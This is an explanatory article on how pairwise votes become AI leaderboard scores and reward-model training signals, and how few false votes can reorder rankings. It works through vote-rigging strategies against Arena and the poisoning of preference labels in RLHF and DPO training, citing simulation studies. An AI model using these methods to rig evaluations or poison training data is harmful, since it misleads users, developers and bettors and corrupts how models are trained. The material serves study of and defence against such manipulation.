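# Robust aggregation of pairwise preferences against manipulated leaderboards and human feedback

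## How pairwise votes become rankings and reward models

Robust aggregation of pairwise preferences means combining many judgments of the form "answer A is better than answer B" so that a limited number of false judgments can change the result only a little. The problem is old in statistics and election theory. It became more important in practice in the 2020s, when companies that develop large language models came to rely on such judgments, which public leaderboards use to rank the models and the companies use to train them. A person who controls some of the judgments can therefore raise a model's rank or change how a model in training learns to answer.

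A *vote* is a judgment that one answer beat another or that the two tied. In training data, it is usually called a *preference label*. A *rater* is the person, account or program that supplies votes or labels. Leaderboards and training pipelines collect votes in different ways, but most turn them into scores with the same formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

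### A vote on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the best-known of these leaderboards. It started in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), describes a free website open to anyone, and the site still works that way.

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one, according to Arena's *How It Works*. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Until then, the visitor can ask the same two models follow-up questions. After the vote, the site picks new models, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026.

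Votes stay honest largely because voters don't know which models they are judging. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after a visitor has seen the models' names, as well as votes from the side-by-side mode, where visitors choose the models themselves. Someone who wants to help a particular model has to wait until the site draws it, then recognise it from its answer alone.

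Visitors don't choose which models they compare. Under Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, every pair includes at least one publicly available model. Public models are mostly equally likely to be selected, but new models and those near the top of the ranking are selected more often. A model joins the public ranking once its score has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. The score calculation weights votes differently to offset the uneven sampling of models. When LMArena released its ranking code, it described this reweighting as a way to treat models with few votes fairly.

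Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that by June 2026 the whole platform had collected more than 82 million votes and drew over 10 million visitors a month. The text leaderboard used far fewer votes, ranking 427 models from 9,241,799 votes on November 22, 2026 (Arena, 2026). Investors had put $200 million into the company the month before, at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*, which cites TechCrunch.

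### From votes to scores

The *Bradley-Terry model* gives every item a single number, its score, and assumes that only the difference between two scores affects who wins. With θᵢ and θⱼ for the scores of items i and j, the probability is

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%.

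Nobody observes the scores, so a program searches for the set of scores under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. The probability of all the votes together, the *likelihood*, is the product of the probabilities of the single votes. In practice the program maximises its logarithm, which is a sum:

log L(θ) = Σ log σ(θ[winner] − θ[loser]), with one term for each vote

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, express the same task as minimising a loss equal to the negative of this sum. They fix one model's score at zero, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Ties commonly count as half a win for each side.

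At the maximum, the slope of this sum is zero. When all votes have equal weight, this means that each model's predicted number of wins, over the comparisons it took part in, equals its actual number of wins. The basic fit therefore depends only on which models met in each comparison and how many comparisons each model won. It doesn't use the rater's identity, the prompt or the date, though Arena's style-controlled rankings add terms for features of the answers, such as length. A false win adds as much to a model's total as a true one. Adding up wins in this way also links the statistical model to the Borda count, an election rule with known weaknesses. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) starts from this link.

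The scores also depend on one another. Suppose model A has been compared only with B, and B has also been compared with C. False votes for C over B lower B's score relative to C's. The votes between A and B haven't changed, so the gap between their scores stays the same and A's score falls with B's. A vote can affect any model connected to the pair by a chain of comparisons. The *comparison graph*, whose nodes are models and whose edges join pairs that have been compared, shows these chains and how many votes support each link.

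Arena publishes its scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Arena describes the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which does not change the predictions. The multiplier of 400 is correct for scores in base-10 logarithms. For the natural logarithms in the formula above, the multiplier is 400/ln 10, or about 174, as in Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings*.

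If a model wins 55% of its comparisons with a rival, its odds of winning are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. The natural logarithm of 1.22 is 0.20, which is the *score gap*, and multiplying that by 174 gives 35 points. The same arithmetic in reverse turns points into a predicted win rate. On November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points at the top of the text leaderboard, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 51%, or an expected margin of about two votes in every hundred.

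The site once used the Elo method as well as its scale. Elo updates a rating after each game, so recent results count more, which suits chess players whose strength changes. In December 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced the move to a Bradley-Terry fit, which counts old and new votes equally. As a side effect, the change removed one opportunity for manipulation, because false votes cast just before an update no longer count more than the same number cast months earlier.

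Arena prints a margin of error beside each score. In an undated copy of its table, the top model has 1,526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes, and the runner-up has 1,522 ± 5 from 20,779. Arena uses these margins to derive a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could hold given every model's interval. Both of these models have a spread of first to third. The margins describe random variation among honest votes and don't protect against dishonest ones. A batch of false votes moves the centre of the interval and, because it adds data, can also make the interval narrower.

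### The same likelihood in training

Developers also train models on some of Arena's votes, since Arena shares part of its visitors' feedback with them. They collect their own preference labels too, from paid raters or other language models.

The standard use of these labels is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has two stages. The developer first trains a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high numbers, usually with a penalty for moving far from where it started. The first stage is a Bradley-Terry fit, as Oyarhoseini and colleagues note in passing. Write r(x, y) for the network's output on prompt x and answer y, with y⁺ for the answer that the rater chose and y⁻ for the other. The loss for one label is

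−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Summed over the data, this is the leaderboard's negative log-likelihood, with the network's output in place of a fixed score.

That substitution can make false votes harder to outvote. A leaderboard estimates a few hundred scores from millions of votes, and honest votes on a pair of models can outnumber false ones. In preference data, a given pair of answers often appears only once, with one label, so if that label is false, no honest label on the same pair contradicts it. Any correction has to come from labels on similar prompts, which adjust the same network. Through that shared network, a false label can also change the reward of answers that no rater has seen.

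A label pulls harder on the network's outputs when it contradicts the network's prediction. Suppose the network gives one answer 1.2 and the other 0.7, so that it predicts a 62% chance that a rater will choose the first. A label that agrees pushes the two outputs apart with a strength of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 (the slope of the loss), while a label that disagrees pushes the other way with a strength of 0.62. The strength can never exceed 1, so a single label cannot have an unlimited pull, but it does not fade as a label becomes less plausible. A leaderboard fit behaves the same way, with model scores in place of network outputs.

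*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method from 2023, removes the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the second stage of RLHF. There the ideal language model π multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model π₀ by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

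−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

DPO also uses the Bradley-Terry likelihood, but it trains the language model directly on the preference labels. False labels therefore affect the language model without first passing through a separate reward model, which a developer using RLHF can test before using it.

### Who gains from false votes

Fleisig and colleagues write that a high rank affects which model users pick, the developer's publicity and funding, and ultimately its revenue. An episode from April 2025 shows that a large company may pursue a high rank without using false votes. Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on the leaderboard, and the site's operators later said that Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They changed their policies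 as a result. Arena also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the users of its paid evaluation service.

Bettors are the other group with an obvious motive to manipulate leaderboards. Prediction markets sell contracts on questions such as which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025), a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that trading on AI questions reached about $20 million in August 2025. Foster McCoy, a trader who monitors the Arena leaderboard, noticed that others were misreading a ranking site in favour of OpenAI's new GPT-5. He bought contracts on Google's Gemini at around 40 cents and sold them at 87 cents within hours. There was nothing improper in that trade, but it shows that a bettor can profit from a price change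 long before the market settles, so a brief, well-timed rise in a model's ranking could be enough for a manipulator.

People submit false labels for training data for other reasons. An attacker may want the trained model to answer in a particular way, and a paid rater may earn more by clicking quickly than by reading.

### Kinds and units of corruption

Vote corruption takes three forms. An *inserted* vote is a false vote added to the record, a *flipped* vote is a real vote with its outcome reversed, and a *deleted* vote is a real vote removed from the record. Oyarhoseini and colleagues call these Add, Flip and Drop, and treat all three as changes to the weight of a vote in the likelihood. Insertion changes the weight from zero to one, deletion changes it from one to zero, and a flip deletes the true vote and inserts its opposite.

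Flipping a vote is therefore more powerful than inserting or deleting one. Suppose that A leads B by 60 votes to 40. An attacker can force a tie by inserting 20 votes for B, deleting 20 votes for A, or flipping 10 votes from A to B. The gap is wider on real data, because the attacker can choose which votes to alter. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the top-ranked model with either three flips or nine insertions.

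An outsider on Arena can only insert votes. Flipping or deleting stored votes requires access to the database or a role in supplying the data. For example, a contractor who reverses the labels an honest colleague would have given has in effect flipped them. Deletion is also worth studying when there is no attack, because a ranking that changes when a handful of votes are removed depends on whether a few visitors happened to vote.

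Studies of *robust aggregation* state their results as a limit on corruption. Some give a *breakdown point*, the fraction of corruption beyond which an attacker can force an arbitrarily wrong answer. Others give a *corruption tolerance*, the number of corrupted votes that a particular claim, such as "model A ranks first", is certain to withstand. Both figures depend on whether the study counts votes, compared pairs or raters.

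The same attack can be large in one of these units and small in another. Suppose 450 raters cast ten votes each on ten models, so that each of the 45 pairs gets 100 votes. Two attackers each flip 45 of the 4,500 votes. The first recruits 45 raters, who each flip one vote on the same pair. The second recruits five raters, who each flip nine votes, so that together they flip one vote on every pair.

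| | Share of votes | Share of pairs | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 raters, one pair | 1% | 2.2% | 10% |
| Five raters, every pair | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

A method that tolerates the complete corruption of 5% of pairs would contain the first attack, even if all 100 votes on that pair were false. It has no guarantee against the second, which affects every pair. A method that tolerates dishonesty in 5% of raters is guaranteed to contain the second attack but not the first. A guarantee for 5% of votes covers both attacks, but a single very active account can exceed that limit. One rater with 300 votes is about 0.2% of the raters here but casts nearly 7% of the votes.

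Converting one unit into another requires more facts about the data. If no rater can cast more than m votes, then k dishonest raters control at most k × m votes, so a limit on votes per account turns a bound on raters into a bound on votes. On an open website, this limit helps only if new accounts are hard to get. In preference data where each pair of answers has one label, the share of labels and the share of pairs are equal. The share of raters can still be very different, since a small team may supply all the labels. If 40 contractors divide the work evenly, each controls 2.5% of the labels.

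Even a share of votes can be misleading on Arena's text leaderboard, because votes are spread unevenly across models. One percent of all its votes is about 92,000, more than twenty times the 4,273 votes involving the top model in the undated table. Reweighting makes a share even harder to interpret, because a vote presumably counts more when the model has few comparisons.

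## How few false votes change a ranking

Anyone who has the voting data can calculate how far one vote moves a model's score, which depends on how surprising the vote is and how many comparisons the model has already had. They can then easily work out how many false votes would close a given score gap.

### The effect of one vote

Write wₙ for the weight that Oyarhoseini and colleagues give to vote n. The fitted scores θ̂ minimise the weighted loss, so at the minimum the weighted gradients of all the votes cancel. A small change in one weight upsets this balance, and the scores shift until the gradients cancel again. To first order, the shift is

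∂θ̂/∂wₙ = −H⁻¹gₙ

The vector gₙ is the gradient of vote n's own loss. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, measures how steeply that loss rises as the scores move away from the values that minimize it. Each additional vote makes this rise steeper, so any single vote moves the scores less.

Suppose the vote is between models i and j. Let p be the predicted probability that i wins, and let y be 1 if i did win and 0 if it lost. The gradient is then p − y in i's position, y − p in j's position and zero everywhere else. Inserting the vote changes the score gap between any two models k and m by about

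(y − p) · (eₖ − eₘ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (eᵢ − eⱼ)

where eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Deleting the vote has the opposite effect.

The factor y − p measures how surprising a vote is. If i had a 90% chance of winning, a win counts for 0.1 and a loss for −0.9, so someone who wants to raise i by deleting votes should look for its losses to weak opponents. Flipping a vote counts for 1, however likely the original outcome was, because it removes one outcome and adds the other.

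If a model has 2,000 battles, all against opponents of equal strength, and every other score is held fixed, H reduces to a single number, the *information* about that model's score. Each even battle contributes p(1 − p) = 0.25, for a total of 500. An inserted win raises the score by 0.5/500 = 0.001, or about 0.17 points on Arena's Elo scale. A flipped loss raises it by 1/500 = 0.002, or about 0.35 points. Closing a 3-point gap takes about 18 insertions or 9 flips, and a 20-point gap takes about 116 insertions or 58 flips.

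These are straight-line estimates. Inserted votes add information as well as pull, so each one moves the score slightly less than the one before. Solving the example exactly gives 123 insertions for the 20-point gap instead of 116. Oyarhoseini and colleagues make a similar correction, called a one-step Newton refinement, for each inserted or deleted vote. Flips need no such correction, because they leave the number of comparisons unchanged. The exact figures for the example are:

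| Gap to close | Inserted wins, 2,000 battles | Flipped losses, 2,000 battles | Inserted wins, 20,000 battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 18 | 9 | 175 |
| 20 points | 123 | 58 | 1,221 |
| 100 points | 779 | 281 | 7,783 |

The number of false votes needed to close a given gap is proportional to the number of battles the model already has. Adding false wins equal to 1% of those battles raises the model's score by about 3.5 points, whatever the size of the leaderboard. For large gaps, the number of false wins needed grows faster than the gap, and a model 100 points behind needs false wins equal to 39% of its existing battles.

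Growth protects a leaderboard less than this scaling suggests, because people also use larger leaderboards to separate closer models. The standard error of a score is one divided by the square root of the information. In the example, moving the score by one standard error takes roughly √n inserted wins, where n is the number of battles: 45 wins for 2,000 battles (2.2%) and 141 for 20,000 (0.7%). So an attacker who only wants to overturn the smallest difference the data can resolve needs a smaller share of the votes as the leaderboard grows.

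The even-battle formula fits Arena's own figures well. In the undated copy of Arena's table, the leader had 4,273 votes and the runner-up had 20,779. The formula gives 95% margins of ±10.4 and ±4.7 points, and Arena printed ±10 and ±5. The leader was 4 points ahead. If all votes weighed the same, the runner-up would have needed about 240 inserted wins to draw level. About 50 inserted losses for the leader would have had the same effect, because each added vote moves a model's score more when the model has fewer votes.

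### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of calculation to look for the few votes on which a ranking depends. Testing every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so the program starts with the leader and its closest rival. It calculates each vote's effect on the gap between them, deletes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and refits all the scores. If the order has not changed, it moves on to the next closest rival. This takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

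Because the program refits the scores, every reversal it reports is real. But it can miss reversals when several votes have a large effect together although none looks important alone, which statisticians call masking. A failed search therefore does not prove that a ranking is safe. Proving that requires a different kind of method ("Certifying how many corrupted votes a ranking withstands").

In the best-known result, deleting two of 57,477 human votes on 64 models from Chatbot Arena, or 0.003%, changed the leader. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, and without them it overtook GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper is inconsistent about which GPT-4 model overtook the other, but deleting a model's losses can only raise it.) One voter had asked how to make Python classes that can be installed with pip, and the other had asked for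 C++ projects for a student's CV. When the researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it rated GPT-4's answer clearly better each time.

The two votes were thus the kind of upset that the formula singles out, but removing two upsets from a model with information of 500 gains it less than 0.7 points. The leader changed more because the two GPT-4 models were so close than because a single vote has much power. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by removing the runner-up from the data. Changing the leader then took 38 deletions. With the second- to fifth-placed models all removed, it took 63, still only 0.1% of the votes.

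In the same ranking, changing the membership of the top three took 29 deleted votes, the top five took three, and the top ten and top twenty took one each. In the top-ten case, the deleted vote was a direct comparison between the two models that swapped. Deleting such a vote is especially effective because it raises one model's score and lowers the other's.

Deleting votes at random has far less effect than deleting selected ones. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials. On each of the eight other datasets, the leader stayed first in every trial that removed a random 1%. Confidence intervals cover only this kind of random variation, so they give little warning that a few particular votes can change the ranking.

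The most resistant dataset was MT-Bench, in which 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students, compared six models on 80 demanding questions. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude-v1 at the top required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and carefully chosen questions explain the difference. That is plausible, but expertise cannot be the whole explanation, since a version of MT-Bench judged by a language model also needed 40 deletions out of 2,400 (1.7%). MT-Bench also had less data per model, with an average of about 1,100 battles each, against about 1,800 in the Arena set. A wider gap between first and second place would produce the same resistance, whatever caused the gap.

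The weakness also appears outside language model rankings. Deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. Replacing human voters with a language model did not consistently make rankings more or less robust. In an Arena dataset of 49,938 votes cast by a language model, deleting nine changed the leader.

### Deleting, flipping and inserting

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the search to flips and insertions and ran it on seven of the nine datasets. The table shows their counts beside those of Huang and colleagues. Each count is a number of changes that was enough to replace the leader. The insertion counts are for an attacker who chooses both the pair and the winner.

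| Dataset | Votes or games | Deletions, Huang and colleagues | Deletions, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, machine judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
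| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

One group changed the ranking on the main Arena dataset by deleting two votes, and the other deleted five. The groups treat ties in equivalent ways, so ties do not account for the difference, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues do not explain it. Both results can be correct, because each group reports the size of a set of votes that its search found and its refit confirmed, and neither claims to have found the smallest possible set. The groups agree on three of the seven datasets. On the other four, the newer search found a larger set, ten times as large on WebDev Arena. The smaller of the two counts is the better guide to how fragile a ranking is, though the true minimum may be lower still.

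By the same reasoning, two flips are enough to change the leader on the Arena data, instead of three. Flipping a vote moves the scores in the same direction as deleting it, but further, so flipping the two votes that Huang and colleagues deleted would also have changed the leader.

On three datasets, the newer search needed exactly twice as many deletions as flips. The formula predicts this ratio for votes in fairly even battles, where a deletion counts for 0.5 and a flip for 1.

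The "none found" entries fit less well. Oyarhoseini and colleagues stopped at 5% of the dataset, which is 167 votes for MT-Bench, and describe these rankings as robust to insertion. But if 46 flips are enough to change the MT-Bench ranking, roughly 100 inserted wins for the runner-up over the leader should be enough too. The search probably missed this because it considers each possible vote only once, while an attacker can cast the same vote many times. With six models, MT-Bench has only 30 possible winner-and-loser combinations. The "none found" entries are therefore weak evidence that a leaderboard is safe from false insertions.

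Some readers may not care which of two models scores higher if their confidence intervals overlap, so Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to rise until its whole interval lay above its rival's. This took 13 times as many changes on average as overtaking the rival on score alone. They ran the test at one chosen boundary in each ranking. For the Arena data, this was between 22nd and 23rd place, where the deletions needed rose from 2 to 19 and the flips from 1 to 12. The factor of 13 therefore doesn't estimate how many more changes a model would need to take first place convincingly.

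Huang and colleagues tried a milder version of the same idea. Arena has published ranks in which a model falls one place for every rival whose confidence interval lies entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. In the human Arena data, deleting 29 votes changed which models shared first place. That is more than two votes, but only 0.05% of the total.

To measure damage to the whole ranking, Oyarhoseini and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and falls by the same amount for each pair they order differently. On the Arena data, flipping 30 well-chosen votes lowered τ to about 0.985, so about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Deleting 30 votes reversed about six pairs. Random flips or deletions left τ close to 1. A few dozen votes can therefore reorder closely ranked models in many places, but most of the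 ranking stays unchanged.

### Simulated rigging campaigns

The searches above assume someone who can see every vote and change any of them. An outsider can vote only on the pairs the site offers. Three groups of researchers have simulated an outsider's attack by adding false votes to old Arena votes and recalculating the ranking.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Arena's developers to simulate an attack on a platform the developers provided. The data contained 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users. The simulated attacker sends a prompt, votes for the target model if it is one of the two that answer, and otherwise leaves without voting. The attacker must recognise the target from its anonymous answer, and the simulation assumes that the attacker is right 95% of the time.

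The model in second place needed 696 false votes to reach first, and the model in fifth place needed 3,127. To cast them, the attackers had to send about 45,000 and 206,000 prompts respectively, because the target appeared in only about one in 65 pairs. Pushing the leader down one place took 557 votes. Most other one-place moves near the top also took fewer than about 1,000 votes, but GPT-4o, which already had 77,509 votes, fell from third to fourth only after 3,125 false ones.

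At the bottom of the ranking, 381 votes moved the model in 129th place up four positions. Huang, Nasr and colleagues think so few votes were enough because weak models have fewer votes overall, and this one had 2,443. Based on the formula, a second reason may be that a weak model loses most of its battles, so each false win is unexpected and counts for much more than 0.5. A top model would have won most of its randomly drawn battles anyway, so a false vote that agrees with the likely result adds little.

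An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes nearly all of the pairs the site offers. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who uses them all, working with about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. For each pair, the attacker chooses a win for either model, a tie or an abstention, whichever most improves the target's score relative to the model ranked one place above it.

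With 20,000 battles to exploit, this strategy raised targets by about 10 places, against about 4 for an attacker who only exploited the target's own battles. The target models were middling or weak ones, which started at around 92nd place. The advantage was largest in short campaigns:

| Battles available to the attacker | Places gained, voting on every pair | Places gained, voting only on the target's pairs |
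|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 50,000 | 22 | 13 |

The right-hand column shows results for the version that abstains on other pairs. Versions that entered ties or random votes on those pairs did worse in the shorter campaigns, which lowers the average across versions at 20,000 to about 4.

The two groups count votes differently, but their results agree. Min and colleagues include battles in which the attacker abstains, so each of their votes corresponds to a prompt in the other simulation. In that simulation, the 129th-placed model needed 24,000 prompts to rise four places, which is close to what Min and colleagues found for an attacker who votes only on pairs that include the target.

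Min and colleagues then made the attacker's task harder. When half of the battles involved models that the attacker could not recognise, the attacker still raised the target 4 to 6 places by voting on every pair. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gain by about one place. The target still rose 5 or 6 places when it was removed from the draw completely.

### Why votes on other models help

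On a large leaderboard where every pair of models has had the same number of even battles, H⁻¹ takes a simple form. Adding a vote raises the winner's score, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves the other scores unchanged. If each model has had 2,000 battles, each of the two scores changes by about 0.17 points, as in the earlier example.

Suppose target A ranks just below rival B, and C is any third model. A false vote for A over C raises A and narrows the gap by 0.17 points. A false vote for C over B lowers B and narrows the gap by the same amount. A false vote for A over B does both, narrowing the gap by 0.35 points. In battles with third models, the attacker can therefore make as much progress by voting against B as by voting for A.

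A vote between two models that are neither target nor rival does not change the gap between those two. This explains why every vote in the smallest sets of deletions found by Huang, Shen and colleagues involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. But an attacker who wants to raise a model ten places has at least ten rivals to overtake, and a vote against any of them helps. Most of the gain in the campaigns of Min and colleagues must come from votes against rivals, since a given target appears in fewer than 2% of randomly drawn pairs.

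The effect depends on the comparison graph, and it disappears if A has been compared only with B, because their scores then fall together. Arena compares most models with many others, so the balanced case is a better guide there. Consistent with this, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that pairs with many recorded votes tended to have less influence per vote.

Fleisig and colleagues reach the same conclusion from election theory. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns points for each one ranked below it. Supporters of A can help it by ranking its closest rival, B, last, below a candidate C that they think is worse. B then loses points although nobody has changed their mind about A. Given the link between the Borda count and the Bradley-Terry fit, the researchers expected leaderboards to share this weakness.

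A manipulator can follow a rule that needs no calculation: vote for the target model whenever it appears, and otherwise vote for the weaker of the two models. In a test on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, with at most 10,000 false votes per campaign, this rule raised models by up to 15 places and brought 15 different models into the top five. A method that needs more computation, because it recalculates the scores before each vote, raised models by up to 20 places but brought only eight into the top five. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the data.

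The rule requires the attacker to recognise both models, or at least to tell which is weaker. Fleisig and colleagues identified open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with more than 80% precision, but models available only through a company's interface with between 40% and 50%.

Attackers can get by with somewhat fewer actions still if they choose their votes more carefully. Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared their own influence scores with Min and colleagues' method, which uses only published scores. In short runs of at most 120 offered pairs, moving a model across a chosen rank boundary took an average of 74 actions with the influence scores and 92 with the earlier method.

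### Near-ties, weak models and the live ranking

The headline figures of two votes or 0.003% of the data are for two models with nearly equal scores, and they assume an attacker who can see all the votes and then choose which to delete. The 10,000 false votes that lifted some models by 15 or 20 places equalled a tenth of the number of honest votes. The evidence therefore does not support the conclusion that almost anyone could put almost any model first.

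Near-ties are also a poor test of an aggregation method. If two models are exactly level, a single vote decides their order under any rule that counts votes, so no robust method can make that order secure. At best, a method can leave the order undecided, as Arena does when it prints a range of possible ranks, or limit how far false votes move a score. A fairer measure of the Bradley-Terry fit's weakness is the 3.5 points a model gains when an attacker inserts wins equal to 1% of its battles. That gain is enough to reorder close competitors, but not to make a weak model look like a leading one.

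All three groups simulated these campaigns by replaying stored votes, not by running them on the live site, and their main simulations counted every false vote. The site already had some defences against bots and suspicious accounts at the time, and the researchers tested others ("Finding and removing dishonest raters"). In January 2025 Arena's developers said, in a note in the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is weak evidence of safety, because they would not have known about a campaign that their checks missed.

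The live text leaderboard has also grown. In November 2026 it used 9.2 million votes on 427 models, 5.5 times as many votes as in the simulations but only about 1.7 times as many battles per model. If votes were spread evenly, the move from second to first place that took 696 votes would now require about 1,160 for the same gap in points. The attacker would need about 250,000 prompts instead of 45,000, because the target would appear less often. But Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so both figures could be much lower for a model that has just joined near the top. Arena also reweights votes, which makes these estimates more uncertain.

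A batch of false wins loses half of its effect on a model's score by the time the model's battles have doubled, if the later votes are honest. A developer who wants a lasting advantage therefore has to keep adding false votes in proportion to the honest ones. A bettor needs the higher rank only briefly, and can add false votes while the model still has few votes.

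## Removing comparisons that contradict the rest

The Bradley-Terry fit counts every vote, even one that conflicts with all the others. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the model uses those results to predict how often A should beat C. A very different result for A against C means that at least one of the three results is inaccurate. Several methods detect such contradictions and delete the suspect pairs before fitting the scores.

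*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) works out how much corruption any method of this kind can survive. An honest process picks some pairs of items and compares each pair L times. An adversary who knows all the results and the true scores can then change the results on some pairs, delete other pairs and add pairs that nobody compared. The paper measures corruption by the number of corrupted pairs rather than individual votes, and the adversary may report any win rate on a corrupted pair. The main theorems assume L is large enough that every clean pair shows its exact win probability, so corruption is the only source of error.

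### A false ranking without contradictions

Odds are easier to work with here than scores. The *strength* of item i is wᵢ = exp(θᵢ). The probability that i beats j is wᵢ/(wᵢ + wⱼ), so i's odds against j are wᵢ to wⱼ.

Agarwal and colleagues give an example with five items, whose true strengths are 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21. Seven of the ten possible pairs have results. An adversary who wants to promote items 1 and 2 doubles their strengths, multiplies the other three by 4/7, and reports the win rates that these false strengths imply. The win rates change only for the three pairs that compare item 1 or 2 with one of the other items.

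| Pair | True win rate of the first item | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 3 | 33% | 64% |
| 1 against 4 | 33% | 64% |
| 2 against 4 | 50% | 78% |
| 1 against 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 against 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 against 5 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 against 5 | 40% | 40% |

The false strengths are 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12. Item 2 rises from a three-way tie for second place to first, item 1 rises from last to second, and the true leader, item 5, falls to third. All seven reported win rates fit these false strengths exactly. Within each group, all strengths changed by the same factor, so the items' odds against each other stayed the same. The adversary has raised items 1 and 2 by 218 Elo points relative to the rest, and no test of these results can detect it.

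### The cut-majority condition

The adversary in the example changed every link between the two groups, but changing half of them can be enough. Suppose four pairs link two groups, and two of them show the true odds while the other two show odds shifted in favour of one group. The data would be the same if the shifted odds were true and the adversary had corrupted the other two pairs, so no method can determine from the data which two were corrupted.

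A division of the items into two groups is called a *cut*. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues is that, in a connected comparison graph with exact win rates on the clean pairs, the true strengths can be identified if and only if, for every cut,

number of clean pairs across the cut > number of corrupted pairs across the cut

The four-pair example shows why the condition is necessary. To see why it is sufficient, suppose two different sets of strengths both matched a majority of the pairs across every cut. Put two items in the same class if both sets give the same odds for that pair. Since the sets differ, there are at least two classes. Take the cut between one class and everything else. The two sets give different odds for every pair across this cut, so each pair's result can match at most one of them, and they cannot both match a majority.

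The condition must hold for every cut, including those that separate a single item from the rest. In the five-item graph, item 2 is compared only with items 1 and 4. If the adversary changes just the result against item 4, the two results imply different strengths for item 2, and nothing shows which is right.

Checking the condition directly is infeasible on a large leaderboard, because 427 models can be divided into two groups in more than 10¹²⁸ ways. The check also requires knowing which pairs are corrupted, and only the attackers know that. The theorem is still useful because it shows which comparison graphs are easy to attack.

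### Why the threshold is one quarter

Agarwal and colleagues then apply the condition to random comparison graphs, in which each pair of items has the same chance of being compared. They limit the adversary to a fraction γ of the pairs that include each item. In large graphs with enough comparisons, the true strengths are identifiable with high probability if γ is below one quarter, but the adversary can almost always make them impossible to identify if γ is higher.

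The weakest cut divides the items in half, so about half of each item's pairs cross it. To match the clean pairs across the cut, the adversary has to corrupt half of the crossing pairs, or about a quarter of each item's pairs. Smaller groups are harder to promote because a larger share of their members' pairs cross the cut. The adversary has to corrupt about 45% of each member's pairs for a group containing a tenth of the items, and about 50% for a single item.

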